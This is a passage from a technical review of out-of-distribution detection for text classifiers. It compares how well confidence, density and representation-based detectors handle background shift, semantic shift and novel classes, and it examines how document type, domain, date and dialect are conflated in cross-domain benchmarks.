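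The confidence detector missed background shifts mostly when they did little harm to accuracy. Its AUROC was at least 0.756 on the five background pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, and at most 0.671 on the other seven, where accuracy fell by five points or less or rose. For example, the SST-2 classifier labels Yelp reviews slightly more accurately than its own test data, so it would be odd if its confidence dropped. Arora and colleagues similarly conclude that, because classifiers generalise well across these sources, adapting them to the new source may be a better aim than flagging it.

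The background pairs were also easy to tell apart by vocabulary. To estimate the best possible result, the authors trained a simple word-count model on actual OOD examples. It reached at least 0.967 on every background pair but only 0.720 on the news pair, where MSP scored higher without seeing any OOD text. The background pairs were therefore easier for a language model that detects unfamiliar words.

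Classifier size also matters. A larger RoBERTa nearly matched density estimation on IMDb against Yelp and performed about the same as the smaller model on the news pair. The authors speculate that larger classifiers keep some background features in their representations. If so, the derivation above describes an ideal classifier more accurately than a real one.

### Where both detectors fail

Challenge sets are test sets that researchers build to expose a known weakness. Most of those in this study target models trained on MNLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

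| ID data | Challenge set | Authors' category | AUROC, density | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | HANS: template sentences that share words but don't follow from each other | background | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| MNLI | "and true is true" added once | background | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| MNLI | "and true is true" added five times | background | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| MNLI | One word replaced with its opposite | semantic | 0.045 | 0.553 |
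| MNLI | Reasoning about numbers | semantic | 0.275 | 0.758 |
| IMDb | Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment | semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 |

In MNLI, when two sentences share many words, one often follows from the other, so a classifier can learn to predict entailment from word overlap. HANS contains many pairs with high overlap but no entailment, and the classifier is confidently wrong on them, so confidence fails to flag them as out-of-distribution. In terms of the equations, overlap counts as a semantic feature in the training data but no longer predicts the label in HANS. Density can still detect the shift because HANS's rigid templates don't resemble MNLI's sentences.

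Density fails on repetitive text because repetition is easy to predict. Once a language model has read "and true is true", it gives the next copy a high probability, so four more copies raise the average probability of the whole text. Pairs that differ by one word have the same effect, since the second sentence mostly repeats the first. The AUROC of 0.045 means that density separated these pairs from MNLI almost perfectly but ranked them backwards. Reversing the score would give 0.955, but you would have to know beforehand that repetition was the problem. Density does poorly on a single added phrase because a few extra words barely change an average over the whole text.

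The edited IMDb reviews are an unusual kind of OOD data because they contain no new class and hardly any new background. Annotators changed as few words as possible to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. Arora and colleagues call this a semantic shift because words that went with one label now occur with the other. But each edited review could well be an ordinary film review, so a detector that accepts it as in-distribution may not be wrong.

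### Later tests

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, tested eight detectors that work on an already trained classifier, here RoBERTa. For semantic shift they took three groups of newsgroup posts, about computers, politics and sports. They trained on one group and used the others as OOD. For background shift they did the same with IMDb, SST-2 and Yelp. That gives six pairs of each kind, and these are the average AUROCs for five of the detectors:

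| Detector | What it uses | Semantic shift | Background shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | class probabilities | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Energy | raw class scores | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| GradNorm | gradients in the output layer | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| KNN | distance to the nearest training texts | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ViM | internal representation and raw class scores | 0.98 | 0.91 |

On average, all eight detectors did worse on background shift than on semantic shift. Of the five in the table, KNN and ViM had the smallest drops, probably because they use the network's internal representation of a text, which holds more background information than the class scores. Energy and GradNorm beat plain MSP only on semantic shift, so a developer who chose a detector using only new-class benchmarks could pick one that is worse than MSP at detecting text from a new source.

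The table does not prove that background shift is harder in general, because computers and sports are very different topics. When Baran and colleagues trained on seven classes of news headlines and held out ten others from the same collection, KNN scored only 0.80 and MSP 0.74.

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, designed a detector called BLOOD that ignores the output entirely. A network passes a text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one vector into the next. BLOOD measures how much the next vector would change if you nudged the current one slightly:

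score_l(x) = Σ_i Σ_j ( ∂h_{l+1,i} / ∂h_{l,j} )²

Here h_l is the vector at layer l. Training tends to make these steps smooth for ID texts, so a high score suggests an OOD text. Computing every derivative would be slow, so the method estimates the sum from 50 pairs of random directions. The semantic shift experiment used the even-numbered newsgroups for training and held out the odd-numbered ones, and the background shift experiment used SST-2 against Yelp.

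| Network | Detector | Semantic shift | Background shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | BLOOD | 0.616 | 0.627 |
| RoBERTa | MSP | 0.695 | 0.543 |
| ELECTRA | BLOOD | 0.625 | 0.594 |
| ELECTRA | MSP | 0.632 | 0.430 |

Jelenić and colleagues describe BLOOD as more effective on background shift than on semantic shift. This is true of its rank, since it beat every rival on background shift and trailed most of them on semantic shift. But its own AUROC hardly differs between the two, and with ELECTRA, another pre-trained network, it is higher on semantic shift. Its rank changed mainly because the rival methods did worse on background shift. MSP, for example, did very badly on Yelp. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that, as in the case above, the classifiers are more confident on Yelp because they do better on its longer reviews than on SST-2.

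MSP scored 0.575, 0.757 and 0.543 in three studies that trained RoBERTa on SST-2 and used Yelp as OOD data. The studies trained their classifiers differently, and Baran and colleagues used only part of the Yelp data. A difference of a few hundredths between two detectors from separate papers therefore means very little.

*Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence about where background information goes. Chen and colleagues changed only the vector that represents the text. They kept the same detector, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text lies from the nearest class of training texts, relative to how widely the training texts scatter. The usual vector comes from the single position in the last layer that feeds the classifier. Chen and colleagues instead averaged over all tokens and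 all layers.

| Shift | ID data | OOD data | Usual vector | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | SST-2 | IMDb | 0.699 | 0.976 |
| Background | SST-2 | customer reviews | 0.755 | 0.823 |
| Semantic | News, 5 classes | other news classes | 0.834 | 0.838 |
| Semantic | CLINC150, known intents | out-of-scope queries | 0.976 | 0.979 |

The averaged vector helped a lot with background shift but hardly at all with semantic shift. There was little room for improvement on CLINC150 but plenty on news. Fine-tuning seems to fit the last layer to the labels and remove other information from it, while the earlier layers keep that information.

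Some of that information is simply sentence length. In a test by Chen and colleagues, a small model predicted a sentence's approximate length with 49% accuracy from the usual vector and 91% from the averaged one. According to Baran and colleagues, SST-2 texts average about 10 words and IMDb reviews about 231. A detector could separate these two sets by length alone, so the jump from 0.699 to 0.976 may be due more to length than to style or subject. The smaller gain on customer reviews is consistent with this explanation.

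All these comparisons use networks from 2019 and 2020. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested larger LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and found that a simple distance between text vectors beat the other detectors. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) applied the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues to text. They compared a language model fine-tuned on the ID data with the original model, which served as the background model. With newsgroup posts as ID and SST-2 as OOD, the plain likelihood from Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008, and the ratio had 1.000.

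The first figure looks like another effect of length, since short sentences have a higher total probability than long posts. The second is impressive, but newsgroup posts and film-review sentences differ in class, subject, length and task all at once, so the test can't show which kind of shift the ratio responds to.

### Can the two kinds of feature be separated?

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that we observe only the whole input, and that dividing it into background and semantic parts is not always easy. For text, they suggest treating stop words as background, but these words can affect the label. "Not" is so common that it would count as a stop word, yet it can reverse the sentiment of a review. Stop words may also provide much of the evidence for a classifier that predicts who wrote a text.

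New classes make it even harder to tell semantic shift from background shift. In the earlier example, the topic classifier's training data didn't contain the word "goalkeeper", so its developers can't check whether the word's frequency depends on the label. The equations alone aren't enough to classify the word as semantic, so the developers rely on their knowledge of what a topic is.

Baran and colleagues replaced each headline with random words from headlines of the same class. The resulting texts have the same source and still contain words that point to the label, but they have no meaning. They don't fit the split, which separates kinds of feature and has no obvious place for a change in how the words fit together. The best detector scored 0.68 on them. Baran and colleagues conclude that the classifier still treats a text largely as a bag of words, and they think such texts should be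 flagged.

Semantic and background features tend to change together, even where you can tell them apart. A new topic usually brings new authors and a new style. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they classify each pair by "the most prominent type of shift" because one type often dominates in realistic cases. That works for clear cases, such as CLINC150, where the out-of-scope queries are requests to the same voice assistant as the known ones, or SST-2 and Yelp, which have the same two labels.

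In less clear cases someone has to judge which change is bigger, and the paper offers no way to measure it. RTE has two labels where MNLI and SNLI have three, but the paper still counts it as a background shift because the task is so similar. MNLI against RTE is also the only background pair on which confidence beat density, which might be because the semantic shift is larger than the paper assumes. But the labels change in the same way between SNLI and RTE, and density did much better than confidence there. Perhaps MNLI's texts are varied enough that a language model trained on them gives RTE a higher probability than one trained on SNLI would.

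More recent work creates these shifts deliberately. *Text Meets Topology* (2025), a benchmark for texts linked in a network, replaces a chosen share of words with synonyms or antonyms. Synonyms change the wording but roughly keep the meaning, which comes close to a pure background shift for most classifiers. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for training text classifiers, follows Baran and colleagues in grading OOD texts by distance. The nearest texts come from held-out classes in the same broad category as the ID classes, the next from held-out classes in other categories, the third from a different dataset, and the farthest are gibberish. Only the first two grades come close to isolating semantic shift, because a different dataset usually changes the background too.

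*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) combines both shifts in experiments on images and text. It removes a randomly chosen class from the training data, so that the class is novel in testing, and then divides the examples of the known classes between training and test data according to an attribute in the dataset's metadata. Researchers can thus vary the background shift and the share of novel examples separately, but only for attributes that are already annotated.

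## The taxonomy of Van Landeghem et al. and its tests

*Benchmarking Scalable Predictive Uncertainty in Text Classification* (Van Landeghem et al., 2022) compares ways of estimating a text classifier's uncertainty in three settings. In in-domain calibration, the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. In cross-domain classification, they come from a different source. In novel-class robustness, some of them belong to a class that was missing in training.

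The three settings form a simple taxonomy, which classifies tests more than texts. A linguist would more likely sort texts by document type, domain, date and language variety. Van Landeghem's (2023) seminar slides, *Meeting Expectations*, instead list covariate shift, concept drift, novelty detection, adversarial shift (deliberate attempts to fool the classifier) and domain adaptation. They have no separate headings for document type, date or dialect. Van Landeghem writes D_in for the distribution of ID data and D_out for the distribution of OOD data, but this notation doesn't specify how the two must differ.

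### The insurance example

Insurers, banks and law firms use classifiers to sort incoming messages and trigger automatic replies. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2020) motivate their work with a hypothetical client who asks to insure a hobby drone and receives an automatic email proposing a car insurance contract. The classifier has no label for drones, so it picks one of its existing labels.

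Firms try to prevent this with a confidence threshold. Messages above it get an automatic reply, and a person reads the rest. Slides of the same title by Van Landeghem (2020) show how the threshold can fail. A classifier gives the label "car policy cancellation" to an ordinary message with 99% confidence, and the label "car policy contract start" to a message from a novel class with 98% confidence. Only a threshold between 98% and 99% would separate the two, and it would probably also send most of the firm's ordinary messages to a person.

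The small convolutional network in the 2020 experiments shows one way this can happen. It processes windows of three, four and five words and keeps only the strongest response of each of its 300 pattern detectors. Its vocabulary is the 20,000 most frequent words in the data, and it discards all others. If "hobby" and "drone", the words that make "I would like to insure my hobby drone" unusual, aren't in that vocabulary, the classifier receives only "I would like to insure my", which looks like the start of a request for car insurance.

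### Leaving one class out

To simulate texts from an unknown class, Van Landeghem and colleagues removed one class from the training data, trained the network on the remaining classes, and tested it on texts that included the missing class. Any label the network could give a text from the missing class was wrong, so its uncertainty should have been higher on those texts.

This test has the advantage of drawing its novel texts from the same collection as the others, so a detector can't identify them by length or style unless the classes themselves differ in those ways. In the terms of *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, the test produces a semantic shift with little background shift.

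They did this with three datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Average words | Removed class | Accuracy with all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval tweets, by sentiment | 64,772 | 3 | 19 | "neutral" | 56.8% |
| IMDb film reviews, by rating | 348,415 | 10 | 326 | 5 out of 10 | 40.5% |
| Reuters news, by topic | 9,120 | 48 | 113 | "Acquisitions" | 92.9% |

They chose the Reuters class with some care. The original Reuters collection allows several topics per article, so you can count how often topics occur together. "Acquisitions" is the second most frequent topic, and 94% of the articles about it have no other topic. Removing it therefore takes out a class that is both common and clearly separate from the rest. (They also dropped all articles with more than one topic, which makes the remaining classes mutually exclusive.)

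To score each measure of uncertainty, they computed its correlation with a variable that marks every test text as ID or novel. For a variable with only two values, the correlation is

r = (m_ID − m_new) / s · √(p(1 − p))

where m_ID and m_new are the average uncertainties of ID and novel texts, s is the standard deviation of uncertainty over all test texts, and p is the share of novel texts. A useful measure of uncertainty has a negative r, because it is higher on the novel texts.

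With dropout, a training technique described below, the correlation for predictive entropy was −0.637 on Reuters, −0.159 on the tweets and −0.164 on IMDb. Whether a text was novel therefore accounted for about 41% of the variance in entropy on Reuters and less than 3% on the other two datasets.

We can roughly convert these correlations to AUROC if we assume that half the test texts are novel and that entropy follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. A correlation of −0.64 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, and −0.16 to about 0.59, which is not much better than chance.

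However, correlation is awkward for comparing datasets because it depends on the share of novel texts. If the two groups' averages are two within-group standard deviations apart, r is −0.71 when half the texts are novel and −0.51 when a tenth are. AUROC would be 0.92 in both cases. Different shares of novel texts might explain part of the gap between Reuters and the other datasets, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

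### Monte Carlo dropout

The 2020 paper was mainly a test of Monte Carlo dropout, a popular way to get better uncertainty estimates from a neural network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random part of the network at every training step, here half the units in certain layers, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training is over. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same text through the network several times, and looks at how much the answers vary. With T runs that give probabilities p̂_1 to p̂_T, the average and the variance are

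p̄ = (1/T) Σ_t p̂_t

σ² = (1/T) Σ_t (p̂_t − p̄)²

Van Landeghem and colleagues used ten runs. Suppose one review gets a probability of 0.5 for "positive" in every run, while another gets 0.9 in five runs and 0.1 in the other five. Both average 0.5, so both have an entropy of 1 bit, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The usual interpretation is that the first review is ambiguous (data uncertainty) and that the network hasn't learned enough to classify the second (model uncertainty). A text from a novel class should then cause high model uncertainty, and earlier researchers expected model uncertainty to increase more than other measures for such texts.

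It reacted least. These are the correlations for five of the fourteen measures in the paper:

| Measure | Tweets | IMDb | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, no dropout at all | −0.112 | −0.134 | −0.338 |
| Entropy, dropout in training only | −0.159 | −0.164 | −0.637 |
| Entropy, Monte Carlo dropout | −0.157 | −0.147 | −0.573 |
| Variance between Monte Carlo runs | −0.073 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Data uncertainty, learned by extra outputs | −0.147 | 0.011 | −0.554 |

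On Reuters, the variance between runs had almost no relation to whether a text was novel. This is the most damaging result, because Reuters was meant to be the easy case. In notes for his talk, Van Landeghem asks why uncertainty shouldn't signal a novel class when the classes are so easy to separate. One possible reason is that the ten runs all use parts of a single trained network, so they can make the same mistake. But the failure depends on the network's design, since the variance between runs scored −0.464 on Reuters when the network also had the extra outputs for data uncertainty.

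Ulmer and colleagues later reached a compatible result with other networks and data. In their analysis, a model's total uncertainty seemed to consist mostly of data uncertainty. If so, the remaining part, which should reveal novel classes, is small.

Using dropout in training helped a lot with novelty detection on Reuters (−0.338 to −0.637), although accuracy rose only from 92.3% to 92.9%. Leaving dropout on after training made entropy slightly worse as a novelty signal on all three datasets, but it improved calibration on two of them. The expected calibration error fell from 0.034 to 0.015 on Reuters and from 0.067 to 0.012 on IMDb, while on the tweets it rose from 0.020 to 0.098. A developer who chose a method by its calibration on ID texts could therefore choose one that is worse at detecting novel texts.

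Van Landeghem and colleagues attribute the weaker detection to higher confidence. Monte Carlo dropout raised the average top probability on Reuters from 0.898 to 0.935, which makes novel texts stand out less. The rise is a little odd, since averaging over runs that disagree usually lowers the top probability.

*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) compares uncertainty measures across several languages and finds that Monte Carlo dropout remains strong under domain shift, where plain softmax scores weaken. This doesn't contradict the method's weaker results in the 2020 experiments, which were about finding texts from a novel class, whereas the 2026 study is about withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong.

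The 2020 results come from experiments that removed one class per dataset and used a single small network trained from scratch. Removing a different class might have given quite different numbers. Van Landeghem also acknowledges that the team did little tuning of the dropout settings.

### Why a middle class is harder to detect

"Acquisitions" is a separate topic, but a rating of 5 lies between two known labels. A review rated 5 out of 10 mixes praise and criticism in much the same words as reviews rated 4 or 6, so removing the 5s from the training data removes hardly any vocabulary. Van Landeghem and colleagues expected the network to predict 4 or 6 for these reviews.

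Uncertainty also has less room to rise on IMDb and the tweets than on Reuters. IMDb has ten classes, so entropy can't exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the network's average with all classes present was already 2.52 bits, about three quarters of the maximum. The average was 81% of the maximum on the tweets but 12% on Reuters, so a text that confuses the network is much easier to notice on Reuters.

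Removing the "neutral" class from the tweet data leaves only "positive" and "negative". A tweet that only announces when a match starts might then get a probability of 0.5 for each, the most uncertain prediction possible. A tweet from someone who loved the goals and hated the referee might get the same probabilities, even though it could well belong to a known class. Both tweets would then have the same entropy, so entropy can't be used to distinguish mixed sentiment from no sentiment.

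Low correlations on ratings are therefore weaker evidence against a detector than a low correlation on Reuters would be. A classifier that calls a 5 a 4 is wrong by only one point, and a user might reasonably prefer that answer to a warning, but no user would want a car contract for a drone. The protocol counts both the 5 and the drone as novel classes because its only criterion is whether the label was in the training data, regardless of how close the nearest known label is.

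### The 2022 benchmark

The 2022 benchmark extended this work to cover six datasets, two architectures (a convolutional network and pre-trained transformers, the family that includes BERT), five uncertainty measures and three experimental setups, according to the slides for Van Landeghem's doctoral defence, *Intelligent Automation for AI-Driven Document Understanding* (2024). It tested six basic methods for estimating uncertainty, or 28 counting all variants, and used five random seeds.

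The three settings ask for different things:

- In-domain calibration: train on one part of a dataset and test on another part. Nothing is missing from the training data except the test texts themselves. The test compares confidence with accuracy, as described earlier for expected calibration error.
- Cross-domain classification: train on one source and test on another with the same task, such as reviews of films and then of something else. The known labels still apply, so accuracy remains meaningful, and you can also check whether uncertainty rises on the new source.
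- Novel-class robustness: train without a class and test with it. Accuracy on the missing class is zero by construction, so all that matters is whether the classifier's uncertainty gives those texts away.

Deep ensembles are the main alternative to Monte Carlo dropout. Developers train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the predictions. The resulting networks make partly different mistakes, so disagreement among them can indicate an unfamiliar text. The drawback is the extra computation, since an ensemble of five networks needs five training runs and five passes over every text.

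Van Landeghem and colleagues combined the two ideas in a hybrid, an ensemble in which each member also uses Monte Carlo dropout. The network learns the dropout rate during training ("concrete dropout") instead of having it set by hand. The reasoning is that runs with dropout explore small variations on one solution, while separately trained networks arrive at different solutions, so the combination covers more possibilities than either method alone. They report that the hybrid was superior at both novel-class robustness and out-of-domain detection, even with fewer members, which reduces the computation needed.

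Out-of-domain detection is a debatable criterion for success here, because when a classifier labels text from the new source accurately, as the SST-2 classifier did with Yelp, there is no reason for its predictions to be uncertain.

The most surprising finding was that pre-trained transformers did much worse at novelty detection, which Van Landeghem and colleagues saw as a limit on their use wherever new classes are likely. Pre-trained models did best in the newsgroup test by Hendrycks and colleagues and the Danish test by Ulmer and colleagues, but those tests changed the whole source, which leaves a pre-trained network many more clues than removing a class does. Baran and colleagues held out classes from a single news collection but didn't compare RoBERTa with a smaller network. Later results for pre-trained models are mixed, and Van Landeghem and colleagues' finding shouldn't be applied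 to current models without a new test.

The public code for repeating the benchmark is a re-implementation of code that ran inside a company. Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues warn in *uncertainty-bench* that it gives slightly different results from the published ones.

### What the settings separate and what they leave together

The settings do well at separating inputs that still fit a known label from inputs that don't. A known label usually fits in cross-domain classification but never fits inputs from a removed class. This is the right distinction for an insurer, because a badly spelled request for car insurance needs an ordinary reply, while a request to insure a drone needs a person to handle it.

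They don't separate the reasons why one source differs from another. The table shows where document type, domain, date and language variety would fall:

| What varies | In-domain calibration | Cross-domain classification | Novel-class robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document type | stays the same if the dataset has one type | changes if the new source has another type, such as tweets instead of reviews | only if the labels are document types, such as "invoice" and "receipt" |
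| Domain | stays the same | usually the intended change, such as films to restaurants | if the labels are topics and a new topic appears |
| Date | a random split gives both parts the same mix of dates | changes unnoticed if the sources come from different years | if time brings a new class, such as drone insurance |
| Language variety | both parts have the same mix | changes if the new source's authors write another variety | only if the labels are varieties, as in dialect identification |

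Changes in medium, topic, time and dialect can all count as cross-domain shift. Suppose a sentiment classifier is trained on film reviews published in British newspapers in 2015 and tested on American tweets about restaurants from 2025. If its accuracy falls by ten points, the cross-domain test can't show how much of the drop comes from the tweets, the restaurants, the ten years or the American English. Measuring that would require test sets that change one of them at a time.

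The word "domain" encourages this mixing. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* cites fiction, letters, telephone calls and biomedical texts as examples of domains from the literature, but also Standard American English and African-American English, so the word covers document type, subject matter and dialect. Baran and colleagues likewise name language evolution and regional conditions as possible causes of background shift, alongside source and writing style.

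How hard the data is to detect can vary widely within such a broad category. When Baran and colleagues trained RoBERTa on news headlines and used the maximum softmax probability as the detection score, the AUROC was 0.75 for tweets, 0.95 for texts in other languages and 0.97 for IMDb reviews. These figures don't show whether a change of document type is harder to detect than a change of language, because the tweets had topics similar to the headlines and the reviews belong to a different task. But a single average over "other sources" would hide that the tweets were much harder to detect than the rest.

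Concept shift, such as "sick" changing from complaint to praise, has no test setting of its own. A cross-domain test might include such cases, but they would show up only as additional errors.

Ulmer and colleagues call the 2022 benchmark the work most similar to theirs but object that it does not "consider the impact of data or language". By "data" they seem to mean the amount of training data, which they varied in their own study, using 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 sentences for Danish, for example. They found that uncertainty estimates on OOD texts could get worse as the training set grew, so a ranking of methods at one size may not hold at another. The objection is fair, but it concerns what the benchmark covered. Even in Danish, or with a quarter of the training texts, the three settings would still put a dialect and a document type in the same category.

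Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the definition of OOD as any difference in distribution, because people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They propose a rival division into transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Reviews with added typing errors would presumably be a transformed distribution, reviews from another website would be a related one, and a removed class would be part of the complement. This division covers artificial changes, which the three settings don't, but a change of dialect and a change of document type could still both count as "related".

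They also provide a template for stating the scope of the shift being studied. For the Reuters experiment, this might be "one topic removed, with the same newswire, period and language". For many cross-domain tests, it would have to list several changes at once.

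## Document type and domain: books, articles, product reviews and social media

A cross-domain test can mix a change of subject, such as from film reviews to book reviews, with a change of form, such as from film reviews to tweets about films.

Van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues (2015), in *What's in a Domain?*, avoid the word "domain" because it can mean either topic or genre, and they use those two terms instead. Topic is the general subject of a document, and it can be broad (sports) or narrow (tennis). They found no single definition of genre in the literature, and use the word for a text's non-topical properties, namely its function, style and text type, so newswire, editorials and readers' comments are three genres. "Document type" is another name for genre. "Domain" in the narrower sense covers subject and source, so two collections of book reviews from different websites share a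 topic but may differ in domain.

### Text as a point in a space of properties

Topic and genre are only two of the ways in which texts differ. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, calls "domain" an overloaded term and proposes a "variety space" in which every text is a point. The dimensions include language or dialect, topic, genre, and the author's age, gender and personality. A domain is a region of this space, with some members more typical than others. A dataset 𝒟 is a sample that depends on these hidden properties, V:

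𝒟 ~ P(X, Y | V)

For a set of film reviews, V might be "English, films, review, written by amateurs around 2005". A change in any one of these can change the joint distribution of texts and labels. Plank admits that nobody knows the number of dimensions or what they all are, so this is more a way of thinking than a method. It helps with the earlier puzzle of the Danish tweet and the Norwegian news article, which differ from Danish news along different dimensions.

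Plank tested the idea with a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. She trained an LSTM on *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested it on other kinds of English text:

| Test texts | Unknown words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 20% | 97.9% |
| Emails | 29% | 92.2% |
| Answers from the web | 27% | 91.9% |
| Twitter, first dataset | 28% | 92.3% |
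| Twitter, second dataset | 52% | 67.2% |
| Reviews by people under 35 | 20% | 86.5% |
| Reviews by people over 45 | 22% | 87.7% |

The tagger's scores on the two Twitter datasets differ by 25 points, and the first dataset is about as hard for it as emails. Knowing that a text comes from Twitter is therefore not enough to predict how well this tagger will do.

Across all of Plank's test sets, which also included three foreign languages, accuracy had a correlation of −0.70 with the share of unknown words. No significant correlation remained when she left out the foreign languages and the second Twitter dataset. The tagger also did about ten points worse on the reviews than on the newspaper's own test set, even though the reviews have about as few unknown words. Something other than vocabulary must be responsible for that gap, possibly including differences in how annotators labelled the reviews.

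### Changing one thing at a time

Four kinds of text are enough to separate document type from domain:

| | Books | Kitchen products |
|---|---|---|
| Review | "The middle drags, but the ending is superb." | "The motor is loud, but it crushes ice well." |
| Social-media post | "that ENDING. read this now" | "blender leaked everywhere again, avoid" |

Suppose a sentiment classifier trained on book reviews correctly classifies 92% of new book reviews, 86% of product reviews, 84% of social media posts about books and 74% of posts about products. Book reviews and product reviews are the same document type, so the 6-point drop between them measures the effect of domain. Book reviews and posts about books have the same domain, so the 8-point drop between them measures the effect of document type.

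The comparison between book reviews and posts about products changes both document type and domain, and its 18-point drop can't be divided between them without the other two cells. Even with those cells, the division isn't exact, because the separate effects add up to 14 points and the other 4 occur only when both properties change. The same 4-point difference appears in the change from reviews to posts, which causes a drop of 12 points for products and 8 for books. One possible reason is that short posts leave out context that would help the classifier with an unfamiliar product.

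This assumes nothing else differs between the cells. If the posts are ten years newer than the reviews, or if different people labelled them by different rules, the measured effect of document type includes those differences too.

### How a new document type affects a classifier

Length is the easiest difference to measure, and it can vary widely even within one document type. *Learning to Share by Masking the Non-shared for Multi-domain Sentiment Classification* (2021) lists the average lengths of 16 review datasets. The longest average, 269 words for IMDb, is nearly thirteen times the shortest, 21 words for MR, a set of short extracts from film reviews. Clothing reviews average 57 words, kitchen reviews 89 and book reviews 159.

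Length matters partly because transformers accept a limited number of tokens. *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (Roussinov and Sharoff, 2023) gives the usual limit at the time as 500 to 4,000. Many newer models accept far more, but developers can set a lower limit to save computing time. Someone who trains a classifier on MR might reasonably choose 64 tokens, which is about 49 words at 1.3 tokens per word. That classifier would process only the first 18% of an IMDb review of average length. Reviewers often begin with the plot and end with their verdict, so the classifier may have to label the review positive or negative from a plot summary.

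Developers can keep the end of the text as well as the beginning, or split the text into chunks and average the predictions. Averaging causes problems with very long texts. A novel of 90,000 words makes about 230 chunks of 512 tokens, and most of them contain no verdict. The classifier would probably label a murder scene "negative". It also makes little sense to label a whole novel positive or negative, although it does make sense for a review of one. A change of document type is usually a background shift, but here it leaves the classifier without a suitable label.

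Longer texts aren't always harder to classify, because they can give more evidence of the writer's opinion. This may be why the SST-2 classifier did well on Yelp reviews.

Where that evidence appears depends on the document's structure. A news article usually puts its main point first, and a post on a question-and-answer site often opens with the question. Roussinov and Sharoff took a random 1,000-character window from each document, partly so that their classifiers couldn't rely on such openings. One Amazon reviewer in their data begins by saying there is little need to review the CD because an earlier reviewer has done it so well, and mentions loving the CD only later. A classifier that received only the opening could easily mistake the review for a complaint.

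Sentence form also varies by document type. Plank cites a finding that imperatives are about a hundred times as common in the annotated web text of the English Web Treebank as in newswire. The imperative "Skip this one" gives a clear verdict without an adjective such as "bad" or "dull", so a classifier trained on statements like "the film is dull" may find few of the cues it learned.

Spelling affects the input before the classifier processes it. Older classifiers with a fixed word list discard a form like "volunteeeers", while newer ones split it into fragments that rarely appeared together in their training data. Preprocessing can also remove useful evidence. Roussinov and Sharoff deleted all numbers and punctuation to hide superficial differences between their sources. That was sensible for their experiment, but in a sentiment classifier it would delete "<3", which Plank gives as another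 way to write "love".

Finally, writers address different people. Product reviewers mostly write for strangers who may buy the product, so they name it and explain what is wrong with it. People commenting on an article can assume that others have read it. In the data of van der Wees and colleagues, a news article reports plans for 13 industrial zones in Yemen, and a reader asks, "What development in Yemen are you talking about?" The question is plainly critical, but its target is clear only from the article.

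### News articles and readers' comments

Van der Wees and colleagues built a real version of the two-by-two table, with two genres and five topics. They collected Arabic news articles and their readers' comments, taking similar amounts of text from both for each article so that the two genres covered the same topics. They translated the texts into English with a phrase-based system, which combines stored translations of short phrases. They had balanced its training data between the genres. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Higher scores are better.

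| Topic | News | Comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 19.2 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| Economy | 19.9 | 15.9 | 4.0 |
| Health | 19.3 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| Politics | 21.3 | 13.6 | 7.7 |
| Security | 19.3 | 16.2 | 3.1 |
| All | 19.9 | 16.0 | 3.9 |

Overall, news scored 3.9 points higher than comments. When the researchers merged the genres and compared topics, the average difference was only 0.6 points. They conclude that genre affects translation quality much more than topic does.

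That is right on average, but politics was the easiest topic in the news and the hardest in the comments, so the two differences partly cancel in the merged scores. Within the comments alone, the topics differ by about 2 points on average, and politics scored 4.1 points below health. The fourth cell of the invented example showed this kind of interaction.

In an analysis of 500 sentences, dialect forms made up a quarter of the unknown words in the politics texts but none in culture or economy. Many of these forms were in the Egyptian future tense, because some of the articles were about elections in Egypt. This suggests that part of the apparent effect of genre on politics is an effect of dialect, even in a dataset designed to separate two properties.

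The kinds of unknown words also differed by genre. In the news, 78% were correct but rare words, such as names and technical terms. In the comments, 43% were spelling errors and another 12% were colloquial. The system had the right translation for 74% of single-word phrases in the news and 56% in the comments.

A translation system has to translate every word, whereas a sentiment classifier can often label a text correctly from the single word "terrible", even if ten words around it are misspelled. Misspellings therefore probably harm classifiers less than translation systems, although both may have trouble with the same texts.

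### Genre classifiers on new topics

Roussinov and Sharoff used document type as the label and changed the topic. Their classifiers sorted English texts into six genres: opinion pieces, instructions, news reports, personal blogs, encyclopedia articles and reviews. People can usually tell a review from a news report whatever the topic, but a classifier might learn that texts about films are reviews and texts about elections are news.

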